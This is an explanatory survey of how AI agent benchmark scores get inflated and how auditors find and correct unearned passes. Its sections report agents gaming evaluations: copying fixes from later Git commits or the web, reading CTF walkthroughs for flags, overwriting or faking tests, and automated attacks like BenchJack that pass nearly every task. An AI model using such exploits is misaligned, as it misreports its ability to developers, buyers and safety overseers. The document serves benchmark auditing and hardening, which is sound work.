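# Inflated agent benchmark scores: finding, measuring and correcting successes that agents did not earn

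## What an agent's benchmark score counts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers and outside testers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic check that returns pass or fail. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. A score is inflated when some of those passes do not show the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, for example because the agent found the answer in the test environment or because a weak check accepted wrong work. Since 2024, auditors have reviewed benchmark runs and found such passes. They made up a few runs in a thousand in some audits, and more than a third of all passes in one.

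Developers announce new models with these scores. R&D World (2026) compiled the launch figures of five models, whose scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, ranged from 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that buyers consult evaluations too. Forecasters use the scores to project trends. The scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes SWE-bench as one of several tests behind the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. Buyers are harmed mostly by scores that are too high, but for a safety framework a score that is too low may be worse, since it hides an ability.

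### One task, taken apart

SWE-bench is a family of programming benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original 2,294 tasks, built from the public history of 12 Python projects. OpenAI later had software developers screen the tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) added 1,865 harder tasks, 731 of them public. Each task in the original benchmark comes from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, that resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. The changes to the program become the *reference fix*, the known correct solution included with the task. The changes to the test files supply the *hidden tests*, which grade a submission and which the agent should not see.

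The task django-11099 is short enough to show in full. It comes from a bug that Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django, a widely used web framework, checked usernames in two places against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so Django accepted usernames that ended in one. Grosse suggested using `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead. The agent receives Grosse's report word for word as the issue text.

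The agent also receives a snapshot of the repository in a container (a packaged software environment that behaves like a small separate computer). Here, the snapshot is Django's code as it stood before the fix. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit, because the average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average reference fix edits 33 lines. The fix for django-11099 edits two. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces this fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in both validators and leaves `^` unchanged. A comment on Grosse's ticket explains that `^` can stay because Django does not run these patterns in Python's multi-line mode, and outside that mode `^` and `\A` do the same thing.

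The hidden tests include fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass after the repair, and pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must still do so, to catch repairs that break existing behaviour. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, lists forbidden usernames for each validator, and each list includes one name that ends in a newline. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. But Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. Damage elsewhere in the project can therefore go unnoticed.

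The *harness* is the software that sets up this environment, runs the agent and then runs the *grader*, which is whatever decides pass or fail. In SWE-bench, the grader is the tests. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, once the agent has finished, the harness prepares the container, applies the agent's patch, runs the tests, grades the results and reports them. The patch passes only if every test in both groups succeeds, and there is no partial credit.

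The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's actions and their results. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) prints parts of a 98,806-character trajectory for django-11099. The agent looked in a directory that did not exist, found the file, and changed both patterns as Grosse had suggested. Two of its test scripts crashed because they lacked Django settings. A third showed that the new patterns rejected a trailing newline, and the agent submitted its patch on that evidence without running Django's own tests. A second agent made the same two edits, but it compared the old and new patterns side by side and ran all 494 tests in Django's authentication suite. The grader works only on the patched code, so these differences do not affect the grade.

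To get from single runs to a score, the benchmark averages. With *M* tasks, and *p*ⱼ for the probability that the agent passes task *j*,

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *M*.

One run per task gives a rough estimate of the agent's probability of solving it, and more runs give a better one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each agent attempts 89 tasks five times, for 445 runs in total. A single task accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the score on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench.

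The score measures a model together with its *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools and returns the results to it. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold.

Other benchmarks keep the same parts and change the work or the grader:

- Terminal tasks, as in Terminal-Bench, ask for a finished piece of work on the command line, such as a compiled program or a configured system; *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution as the parts of each task.
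- Security challenges, as in Cybench, hide a secret string called a flag behind a weakness that the agent must exploit, and the grader checks the string.
- Web tasks, as in WebArena, have the agent operate websites, and the grader may match text in its answer or ask a language model for a verdict.
- Computer-use tasks, as in OSWorld, take place in ordinary desktop programs, and scripts typically inspect the state of the machine afterwards.

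### Passes without the ability, and the reverse

An *unearned pass* is a run that counts as a success without showing the ability being measured. Two quite different things fall under it.

A *wrong pass* is a pass given to work that does not do what the task asked. Suppose an agent fixed the Django patterns with `\Z` but also switched on multi-line mode, in which `^` matches at the start of every line. The validators would then accept a name consisting of forbidden characters, a newline and then "joe", which is a worse flaw than the one the agent fixed. The run would still pass, because no name in the two test lists has a newline anywhere but at the end, and the validators would give the right answer for all of them.

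A *retrieved pass* is a pass given for a correct solution that the agent looked up during the run. An agent on the same task could open Django's current code on the web and copy the two lines. The patch would work, but it would be no evidence that the agent could fix a bug that nobody had fixed before. A *run-time leak* is any answer the agent can reach while it works, whether in files, in repository history or online. In *training contamination*, by contrast, the tasks or answers were already in the model's training data, so the agent doesn't need to look anything up.

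Grosse's report contains a working solution, and an agent that pastes it in is a borderline case because it has hardly reasoned about regular expressions. Some researchers treat such hints as leaks. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often suggest fixes. Their view seems better here because the benchmark deliberately gives the agent this text, which makes using it part of the task. A *shortcut*, by contrast, is a way to pass without doing the work that the task is meant to measure.

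Hamin and Edelman make a similar distinction in different terms. They call it "solution contamination" when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a gap in the scoring. Wrong passes include more than grader gaming, because tests can also miss an agent's honest mistake. The definition of an unearned pass doesn't require bad intent, so an auditor who looks only for cheating will undercount unearned passes.

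Unearned passes can come from the environment, the tests, the harness or a language model acting as judge. The environment may contain the answer. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that an agent with unrestricted shell commands can find existing fixes in a repository's version history or fetch the patched code over the network. The tests may check too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that human reviewers marked 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as having tests that an incomplete fix could pass, while an automated pipeline marked 4.1%. The harness may fail to separate the agent's work from the grading. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, which left correct results in the processor's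 memory, where a submitted program could read them. Finally, a language model acting as judge can be wrong about whether the agent did the work, so Zhu and colleagues want benchmark builders to measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it.

Graders also reject correct work, which is called an *undeserved failure*. In the SWE-bench task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue text. An agent can solve the stated problem completely and still fail because it chose another name. A benchmark can therefore overstate ability on some tasks and understate it on others, so finding unearned passes does not by itself prove that the total is too high.

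### A fifth of the passes, or twelve points

Audits report their findings as percentages, but often of different totals. Suppose an agent passes 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and an auditor finds that 12 of those passes were unearned. The auditor could report that a fifth of the passes were unearned, or that the score falls by 12 percentage points, from 60% to 48%. A reader who mistook "a fifth" for 20 percentage points would wrongly correct the score to 40%. Another auditor might report "25% inflation" from the same data, because the original score was 1.25 times the corrected one.

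The number of points lost is the original score multiplied by the share of passes that were unearned. If a fifth of the passes were unearned, a score of 30% falls by 6 points and a score of 90% falls by 18. Losses of this size matter for rankings. In the launch figures that R&D World collected, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro by 80.0% to 69.2%, a gap of 10.8 points, which is smaller than the 12 points in the example.

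In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models with web access on 23 Cybench security challenges. The 506 baseline runs included no instruction against cheating.

| What the figure describes | Count | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Drop in the average score, from 41.5% to 26.1% | 78 | 506 runs | 15.4 points |
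| Runs with any attempt to cheat, successful or not | about 167 | 506 runs | 33.0% |

Any of these three figures could be reported in a headline as "the cheating rate". Hamin and Edelman's figure of 0.3% for Cybench is a lower bound and a share of all logs, so the comparable figure is 15.4% of runs, not 37.1% of passes. These two rates still differ about fiftyfold, and the choice of denominator doesn't explain the difference. The two audits examined different runs, and Kouremetis and colleagues counted every pass with a sign of cheating in its trajectory, whether or not the agent needed what it found.

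Sometimes the denominator is only a selection of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the audit is mainly evidence of undeserved failures.

Even with the right denominator, "12 points too high" can mean two things. It can mean that 12 points of the score have no evidence behind them, which the count directly supports. It can also mean that the agent would have scored 48% if the shortcuts had been closed. That does not follow if the 12 points were retrieved passes, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks unaided. The two readings differ widely in a case from Kouremetis and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges in the baseline condition but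 cheated on 11 of those, leaving 8 clean passes, or 35%. When the researchers told it to solve the challenges legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution, it passed 20, all cleanly.

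## Checking whether the test environment contains the answer

The easiest check doesn't require running an agent. The auditor opens the task environment exactly as an agent would receive it and lists every place from which the agent could get the solution. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues name "answers shipped with the test" as one of eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks. Unlike the agent, the auditor already knows the answer, and can search the environment for the exact text of the reference fix, the hidden tests or the flag.

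The inventory shows what an agent could have copied, but the auditor needs the trajectories to determine whether any agent did.

### How a later fix stays in an old repository

SWE-bench and most benchmarks like it supply each task as a repository in Git, the program most open-source projects use to record changes to their code. A *commit* is a saved state of the whole project, with a message, a date and an identifying string called a hash. Each commit also stores the hash of its parent, the commit before it, so Git can trace any commit back to the start of the project. A commit stores nothing about what came after it, so Git needs a name that points to newer commits to find them. A *branch* is a name that moves along with the newest commit on a line of work. A *tag* is a name that stays on one commit, usually a release. A *remote* is the saved address of another copy of the repository, typically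 the project's public copy on GitHub. Git also records where that copy's branches stood at the last download.

Suppose a benchmark builder wants Django as it was just before the fix in django-11099. The obvious method is to download the whole repository and tell Git to go back to the commit before the fix. Git then changes the project's files to match that commit, but every commit up to the present, including the fix, remains on the disk in a hidden folder named `.git`.

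Deleting the remote removes the saved address of the public copy that contains the fix, along with Git's record of the branches there. It does not delete the commits that Git has already downloaded. The tag of any later release still points to them, as does any local branch that the builder did not move back. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes container images in which the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the buggy state that the agent had to repair.

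In such an image, an agent working on django-11099 would need two commands:

```
git log --all --oneline -- django/contrib/auth/validators.py
git show <hash>
```

The first command lists the commits that changed the file containing the faulty patterns. The `--all` flag makes Git search back from every branch and tag, not just the current commit, so the list includes the later fix. The second command prints what the chosen commit changed. Neither command uses the network, so cutting the container off from the internet does not stop this leak.

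Deleting the branches and tags as well is not enough. Git keeps a local log, the reflog, of where its references used to point, and it retains commits that no reference reaches until a clean-up command removes them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts in programming tasks, lists reflog inspection and direct queries to Git's object database among the signs that an agent is searching the history for the answer. The clean-up can also fail silently, so *Arctic-SWE* checks afterwards that no references or remotes remain. In one earlier training run, this check revealed after 240 steps that the clean-up was missing.

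An auditor can also check more directly by looking up the fixing commit in Git by its hash. If Git can print the commit, so can the agent. A text search is still worthwhile when the lookup fails, because projects often copy a fix onto a second branch, where the same change has a different hash.

### The discovery in SWE-bench Verified

In September 2025 a GitHub user, jacobkahn, opened an issue in the SWE-bench repository (number 465) titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. The agent searched the pytest repository's history and found the later commit that fixed the bug. It noted that the bug "was already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest" and that it should apply the same fix to its own copy, version 5.2.4.

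This reads more like diligence than a plan to cheat. A programmer who finds a bug in an old version would, with good reason, check whether a newer version has fixed it. On this benchmark, though, a pass obtained this way is a retrieved pass.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied that this was an ordinary bug. Their code already included steps to hide later history, which they had wrongly believed were sufficient. The team had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, because only recent models seemed to exploit it, and only on a small fraction of tasks. One member suggested that the models might have learned to do this in training.

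*Arctic-SWE* later documented how that can happen. During training on unprotected repositories, the share of a 9-billion-parameter model's attempts in which it tried to access later commits rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Copying the fix earned reward, so training reinforced it. This makes the team's explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that Claude 4 Sonnet learned the habit the same way.

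The team also said that the flaw did not change the overall trends, but at that point they had made only a quick preliminary search of old runs and had no automatic way to check the rest. CAISI later searched its own SWE-bench Verified logs for the same behaviour. Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits in some runs, but never the one with the reference fix for its task. In one of these runs, it searched the history for a particular string of digits and found a later commit that changed the tests for the bug. An inventory should therefore look for the hidden tests as well as the fix, since the tests show exactly what a patch must do.

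### The same flaw in other benchmarks

The same leak appeared in SWE-Bench Pro after it had been publicly reported in an earlier benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces it through two reports on SWE-Bench Pro's GitHub page, issue 7 in 2025 and issue 93 in 2026. In June 2026, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* still found later commits in the public SWE-Bench Pro containers. In October, *Arctic-SWE* found that the SWE-Bench Pro images still held the fixing commits, while the SWE-bench Verified images were clean. Dan and colleagues removed the commit history from their revised version.

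*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* also shows that the presence of a leak doesn't reveal how much it inflates scores, because the effect depends on the agent's habits and instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored between 3 and 4 points higher in the leaking containers than in cleaned ones. When the instructions told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the Git history, its score rose by 17.13% over the cleaned version.

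*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that later commits had been only partly removed from SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the format to other programming languages. The code that built its images removed later history only from Python repositories. For other languages, it deleted the remote but left the commits in place. Some task descriptions also contained the pull request number, which an agent could use to look up the solution. Because SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, an auditor who found it clean could not have concluded anything about SWE-bench Multilingual.

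### IQuest-Coder-V1

An old copy of a benchmark can still contain a leak that the maintainers have since fixed. At the start of 2026 IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models, and claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a surprising score for a model with 40 billion parameters. Outside readers examined the trajectories IQuestLab had published and found that the agent had looked up later commits. According to Wang and colleagues, who cite an issue on the model's GitHub page, the agent copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history.

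A technical review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, attributes the error to outdated container images that still exposed later commits. SWE-bench's maintainers had fixed their own images months earlier. IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment, and its project page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, now lists a score of 76.2%.

A score of 81.4% on 500 tasks is 407 passes, and a quarter of those is about 100. If the model had been unable to solve any of those 100 tasks by itself, its score would have dropped to about 61%, but it dropped by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. The model may have been able to solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied, or the quarter may include runs in which the agent read the history without copying from it. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

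An auditor should inspect the images that produced a published score, because those images may contain answers that the current version of the benchmark does not.

### Answers outside the history

The fix for a real bug is usually public, so an agent with web access can find it without searching the repository's local history. CAISI allowed internet access in its SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install the packages they needed, and OpenAI's o3 used it to download the current version of the code it was supposed to repair. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that agents took fixes from the web far more often than from the repository's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out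 that blocking only one of these sources achieves little, because the agent can get the same fix from the other.

An agent can also get the fix through a package manager. In CAISI's logs, o3 also used `pip`, Python's standard installer, to download the newest release of the library it was meant to repair, and then read the source code. A harness that blocks GitHub but allows access to a package index therefore still exposes the fix, unless the index excludes releases newer than the task. Installing a recent version of the library when building the image causes the same leak.

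Cybench took its security challenges from past competitions, and competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs after such events. CAISI found a run in which GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs and searched them for "HTB", the first letters of the flag. It then submitted the flag it found.

Benchmark builders sometimes leave the answer in the test environment. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a task configuration file that was not meant for them. Wang and colleagues point out that one part of NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, keeps 5,000 questions and their correct answers in a file in a public GitHub repository. An agent that can read the file only has to look up its question to get the answer.

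The task text can also reveal too much of the solution. The people who wrote the instructions for SWE-Bench Pro could see the solution. Dan and colleagues found that some instructions described the reference fix file by file or copied expected values from the hidden tests. They repaired 18 tasks for this reason and discarded 4. These hints came from the solution itself, unlike the suggestion in Grosse's Django report.

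The inventory for a programming or security benchmark then looks roughly like this:

| Place | What an agent may find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repository history | The fixing commit and its tests | Request the fixing commit by hash; list all branches, tags and remotes |
| Files in the container | Reference fixes, hidden tests, flags | Search the whole disk, including configuration files, for text from the answer |
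| Installed packages | A later version of the code under repair | Compare version dates with the date of the task |
| Package indexes | The same later version, by download | Request a newer release from inside the container |
| The web | Merged fixes, walkthroughs, copies of the benchmark | Try to open these pages from inside the container |
| The scaffold's own web tools | The same pages | Read the scaffold's settings and try each tool |
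| Task text | Steps or values taken from the solution | Compare it with the reference fix and the hidden tests |

The scaffold needs its own row because some scaffolds run web tools outside the container, where the container's network block has no effect. Dan and colleagues had to switch these tools off separately.

Network rules also need to be tested from inside the environment, because the agent may be able to change them. Many harnesses direct traffic through a filtering server using environment variables, which are settings that the agent can see and delete. *Arctic-SWE* enforces its block at the network layer instead. Each container also tries to reach several forbidden addresses when it starts, and the run aborts if any of them responds.

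### When looking things up is legitimate

Programmers routinely read old commits, documentation and web pages, so a benchmark that forbids all of them is rather artificial. CAISI rules out information that goes beyond what the evaluation intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting it imitates. By that rule, an agent repairing Django's username patterns may read their earlier history, which a developer at the time could have read, but not the later commit that corrected them. Similarly, an agent solving a security competition challenge may look up how an encryption method works but may not read a walkthrough, because contestants would not have had one during the competition.

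In some benchmarks, the task is to investigate a project's history. *SWE-Time* (2026) gives an agent a report of something that used to work and has since broken, along with the project's Git history up to a set date. The agent may inspect, compare, build and test old versions, so a run with many `git log` commands is what the designers intended. The benchmark withholds the developers' own verdict on which commit caused the fault.

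Cases are harder to judge when the repository's history contains nearly the same fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* examines a run in which the agent searched the history for an issue number and found a commit with the exact change that the current bug required. The agent's edits followed that commit almost line for line, and its closing message referred to "the fix pattern used before". The paper treats this as leakage, and its default harness replaces the whole history with a single commit. But if the commit was older than the bug report, as the agent's message suggests, a human maintainer could have used it too, so using it would be fair by CAISI's standard unless the benchmark's rules forbade it. The pass would then show that the agent can find and reuse an earlier fix, which is a real skill, though narrower than working out a repair from the code.

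Blunt rules avoid such judgements, but they can also block or penalise legitimate work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval, while acknowledging that some bug reports link to pages or images that an agent may need to understand the problem. It also bans `git log` and `git show`. Where a scaffold can't disable these commands, the evaluation searches the trajectory afterwards and counts any pass that contains one of them as a failure. An agent that ran `git log` only to see why a function was written a certain way, and then fixed the bug itself, would fail under this rule.

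## Checking whether the grader can be fooled

An agent can also pass without finding the answer if the grader accepts work that doesn't solve the task. To test for this, the auditor runs a script or agent that tries to get a pass without doing any of the task. Any pass it gets is unearned, so the auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the work.

### Submissions with a known result

The simplest attacks need no language model. An empty submission must fail, and an agent that starts, does nothing and stops must score zero. The auditor gives the empty submission directly to the grader. The do-nothing agent runs through the whole harness, which also tests how the harness handles a run that produces no output. The reference fix must pass, because a grader that rejected everything would satisfy the other two checks.

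SWE-bench rejects an empty patch because its fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code, but an agent that does nothing can pass some TAU-bench tasks. TAU-bench agents handle requests from simulated airline or shop customers, and the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, *τ-bench*, 2024). Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

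Subtracting the 38% from GPT-4o's score would be wrong, because GPT-4o may have looked up the ticket and correctly refused on some of the impossible tasks, and wrongly changed the booking on others. The grader scores a correct refusal the same as silence, so the score doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's passes came from these tasks.

Other trivial agents catch flaws that a do-nothing agent misses:

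| What the agent does on every task | What it passes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% of TAU-bench airline tasks, 6% of retail tasks, 4.4% of WebArena | Zhu and colleagues |
| Prints all the data it can reach | 40% of TAU-bench airline tasks, 9.6% of retail tasks | Zhu and colleagues |
| Declares the task impossible | 30 of 369 OSWorld tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| Gives one fixed list of common short answers | 52 of 812 WebArena tasks, even after repairs | Wang and colleagues |

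Zhu and colleagues included these baselines in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its 43 items cover whether a task requires the ability in question, whether a pass means success, and how a benchmark's builders report its weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, six had an automatic way to show that the tasks were solvable, but only GAIA reported a trivial baseline, a search engine. Benchmark builders still use the checklist. *MultiVerse* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark and five similar ones, and reports the best result for its own, 28 of 33 applicable items.

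### What graders wrongly trust

A grader trusts information when it uses it without checking it independently. Terminal-Bench gives the agent administrator rights in a container and later runs the tests in the same container, so the agent can replace programs that the tests depend on. Grading in a fresh container would prevent this, but it would not be enough for SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's patch can interfere with the tests. The SWE-bench harness restores the official test files but leaves other files that the patch added. These may include settings files that the test program loads automatically, which can change the reported results.

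SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. The password stopped agents from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with trivial ones.

Answers stored beside the task are a run-time leak, which the inventory of the environment should reveal. They can also fool a grader that only compares answers, because it doesn't check how the agent got them. WebArena kept the answers to all 812 of its tasks in files on the disk of the machine that ran the agent. The GitHub user moogician, whose earlier audit produced 45 working attacks on 13 benchmarks, pointed out that an agent could read these files without visiting any website.

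Some graders don't check whether the agent did the task. One check in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical workplace tasks, confirmed only that the last message came from the agent, so any message passed. A Terminal-Bench task asked for fast functions in the programming language C. One test confirmed that the functions existed, but no test called them, so an agent could pass by supplying empty functions and doing the calculation elsewhere.

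Missing results can count as success too. Terminal-Bench's harness checked whether every test result it had found was a pass. If it found no results, the check succeeded because there were no failures.

CVE-Bench asks agents to attack websites. One goal was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents consistently passed this part in trial runs. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the success rate fell by 10%.

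KernelBench asks for programs that match a reference program's output but run faster. Its grader ran the reference program first and left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory. When the submitted program then requested space for its own output, it could receive the block that still held those results. A program that computed nothing would then appear to have produced the right answer very quickly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists programs of this kind among the cheats that the benchmark's maintainers had already seen. A do-nothing baseline for KernelBench has to be a valid program that requests its output space and leaves it untouched, because an empty file would not have exposed the flaw.

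KernelBench had a similar problem because it drew its test inputs at random from a uniform range. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the output of some functions barely changes across such inputs. For example, relu(*x* − 2) equals *x* − 2 when *x* is above 2 and zero otherwise, so if all the test inputs are below 2, a program that always returns zero passes.

### BenchJack's attack on ten benchmarks

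Wang and colleagues automated this kind of attack in May 2026 with a system called BenchJack, which directs a coding agent, Claude Code. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then searches the code for flaws. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it and revises it to raise the score. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way, use an ordinary scaffold and leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run. It may use only information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. A script supplies the model's replies, so no model has to find the cheat during the run.

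BenchJack found 219 flaws in eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs the agent's text as code.
- The agent's answer can contain instructions to a language-model judge.
- Text matching is too loose.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts output that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions it does not need.

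Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the total of 219 is a poor guide to how far a score could rise. One flaw in the shared grading code was often enough to pass nearly every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the attack | What the benchmark wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Test reports that the patch could alter |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | Result files that the patch could rewrite |
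| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | Programs that the agent could replace |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | A score file that the agent could write |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Text and files from the agent's machine |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Answers that the agent's browser could open |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | The agent's code, run inside the grader |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Hidden answers that public data could reveal |
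| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Test programs that the agent could replace |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | The agent's answer, run as code |

Wang and colleagues describe the results on nine of the ten benchmarks as near-perfect. AgentBench is the exception because the attack worked only on its database tasks. The attack failed on nine SkillsBench tasks because containers did not load, not because a defence stopped it. The Terminal-Bench figure needs some care because the paper lists 89 tasks in its overview but 241 in its detailed results.

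The attacks on WebArena and MLE-bench seem to go beyond BenchJack's own rules. Some WebArena tasks use a language model as judge, and the script that stood in for the agent's model also answered the requests meant for the judge. An ordinary agent could not do that, so 812 overestimates what an agent could obtain by itself. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the attack downloaded the original public data and reconstructed the hidden test answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. The leak is real because MLE-bench agents have network access, but the attack retrieved the answers rather than fooling the grader.

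### Attackers that cannot read the grading code

BenchJack studies the grading code before it attacks, which an agent in an ordinary run usually can't do. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested attackers that could not see the grading code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections and told them to pass without doing the work.

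The models passed in 4,848 runs, but in some of these they solved the task properly despite being told to cheat. A language model reviewed the passing trajectories and classed 3,632 (75%) as cheating. These 3,632 runs covered 323 tasks, 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. That check could not reveal cheating that the reviewing model had missed, so the true number may be higher.

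One task asked for a virtual display that worked at three resolutions. An agent instead replaced the program that reports the display's resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Other agents passed the task using other cheats, so blocking one would not have stopped the rest.

These attackers successfully cheated on 13 of the 89 tasks (15%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried. Access to the grading code probably explains much of the difference. The 15% is a more useful estimate of what current agents could do in a normal evaluation, though it still comes from agents that were told to cheat.

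### Exploitable and exploited

A benchmark is exploitable if an agent could get an unearned pass on it, but it has been exploited only if an agent did so in the runs that produced a score. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) similarly distinguishes an exploit, a way around the grader, from a successful reward hack, a run that uses an exploit to get the reward without completing the task.

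Reports of these attacks make it easy to confuse a score that could be inflated with one that has been. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier attack by the BenchJack team that scored 100% on six benchmarks. moogician correctly warned that a startup's leaderboard score "might be inflatable by anyone who reads the eval script", but that doesn't mean anyone has inflated it. Wang and colleagues say that they did not show models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct.

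The attacks are consistent with a wide range of score inflation. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 13 vulnerable tasks could add anywhere from zero to 14.6 unearned percentage points to an agent's score, depending on how many it passed by cheating. For SWE-Bench Pro, BenchJack's result allows anything from zero to the whole score. An agent that used BenchJack's exploit in every run would score about 100%, so GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6% at launch, did not do that, though it could still have cheated in some runs.

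To show that a particular score is inflated, an auditor needs the trajectories and submissions behind it. The case against IQuest-Coder-V1, for instance, rested on its published trajectories. The auditor must find a run that used the flaw, then check the work itself or regrade it without the flaw to establish whether the pass depended on the flaw. Otherwise the auditor may discount an earned pass, since even agents told to cheat solved some of Zhong and colleagues' tasks properly.

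New experiments can measure how often agents use a flaw without being told to. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known weaknesses to 89 terminal tasks, such as a hidden solution that the agent can reach, and records each time an agent accesses them. Every recorded access is real, but other kinds of cheating go unrecorded, so the measured rate is a lower bound on cheating in these tasks. Agents may use a benchmark's original flaws more or less often than the planted ones.

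A flaw that no agent has used may not have affected past scores, but a stronger agent may find it later. SWE-bench's maintainers did not notice the leak in its repository history until recent models began to use it. Terminal-Bench 2.0's builders spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and also ran an agent that tried to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor asked the newer Claude Opus 4.5 to review the tests, and it still flagged 15 of the 89 tasks. Gabor judged two of these to be false alarms and could not assess another three.

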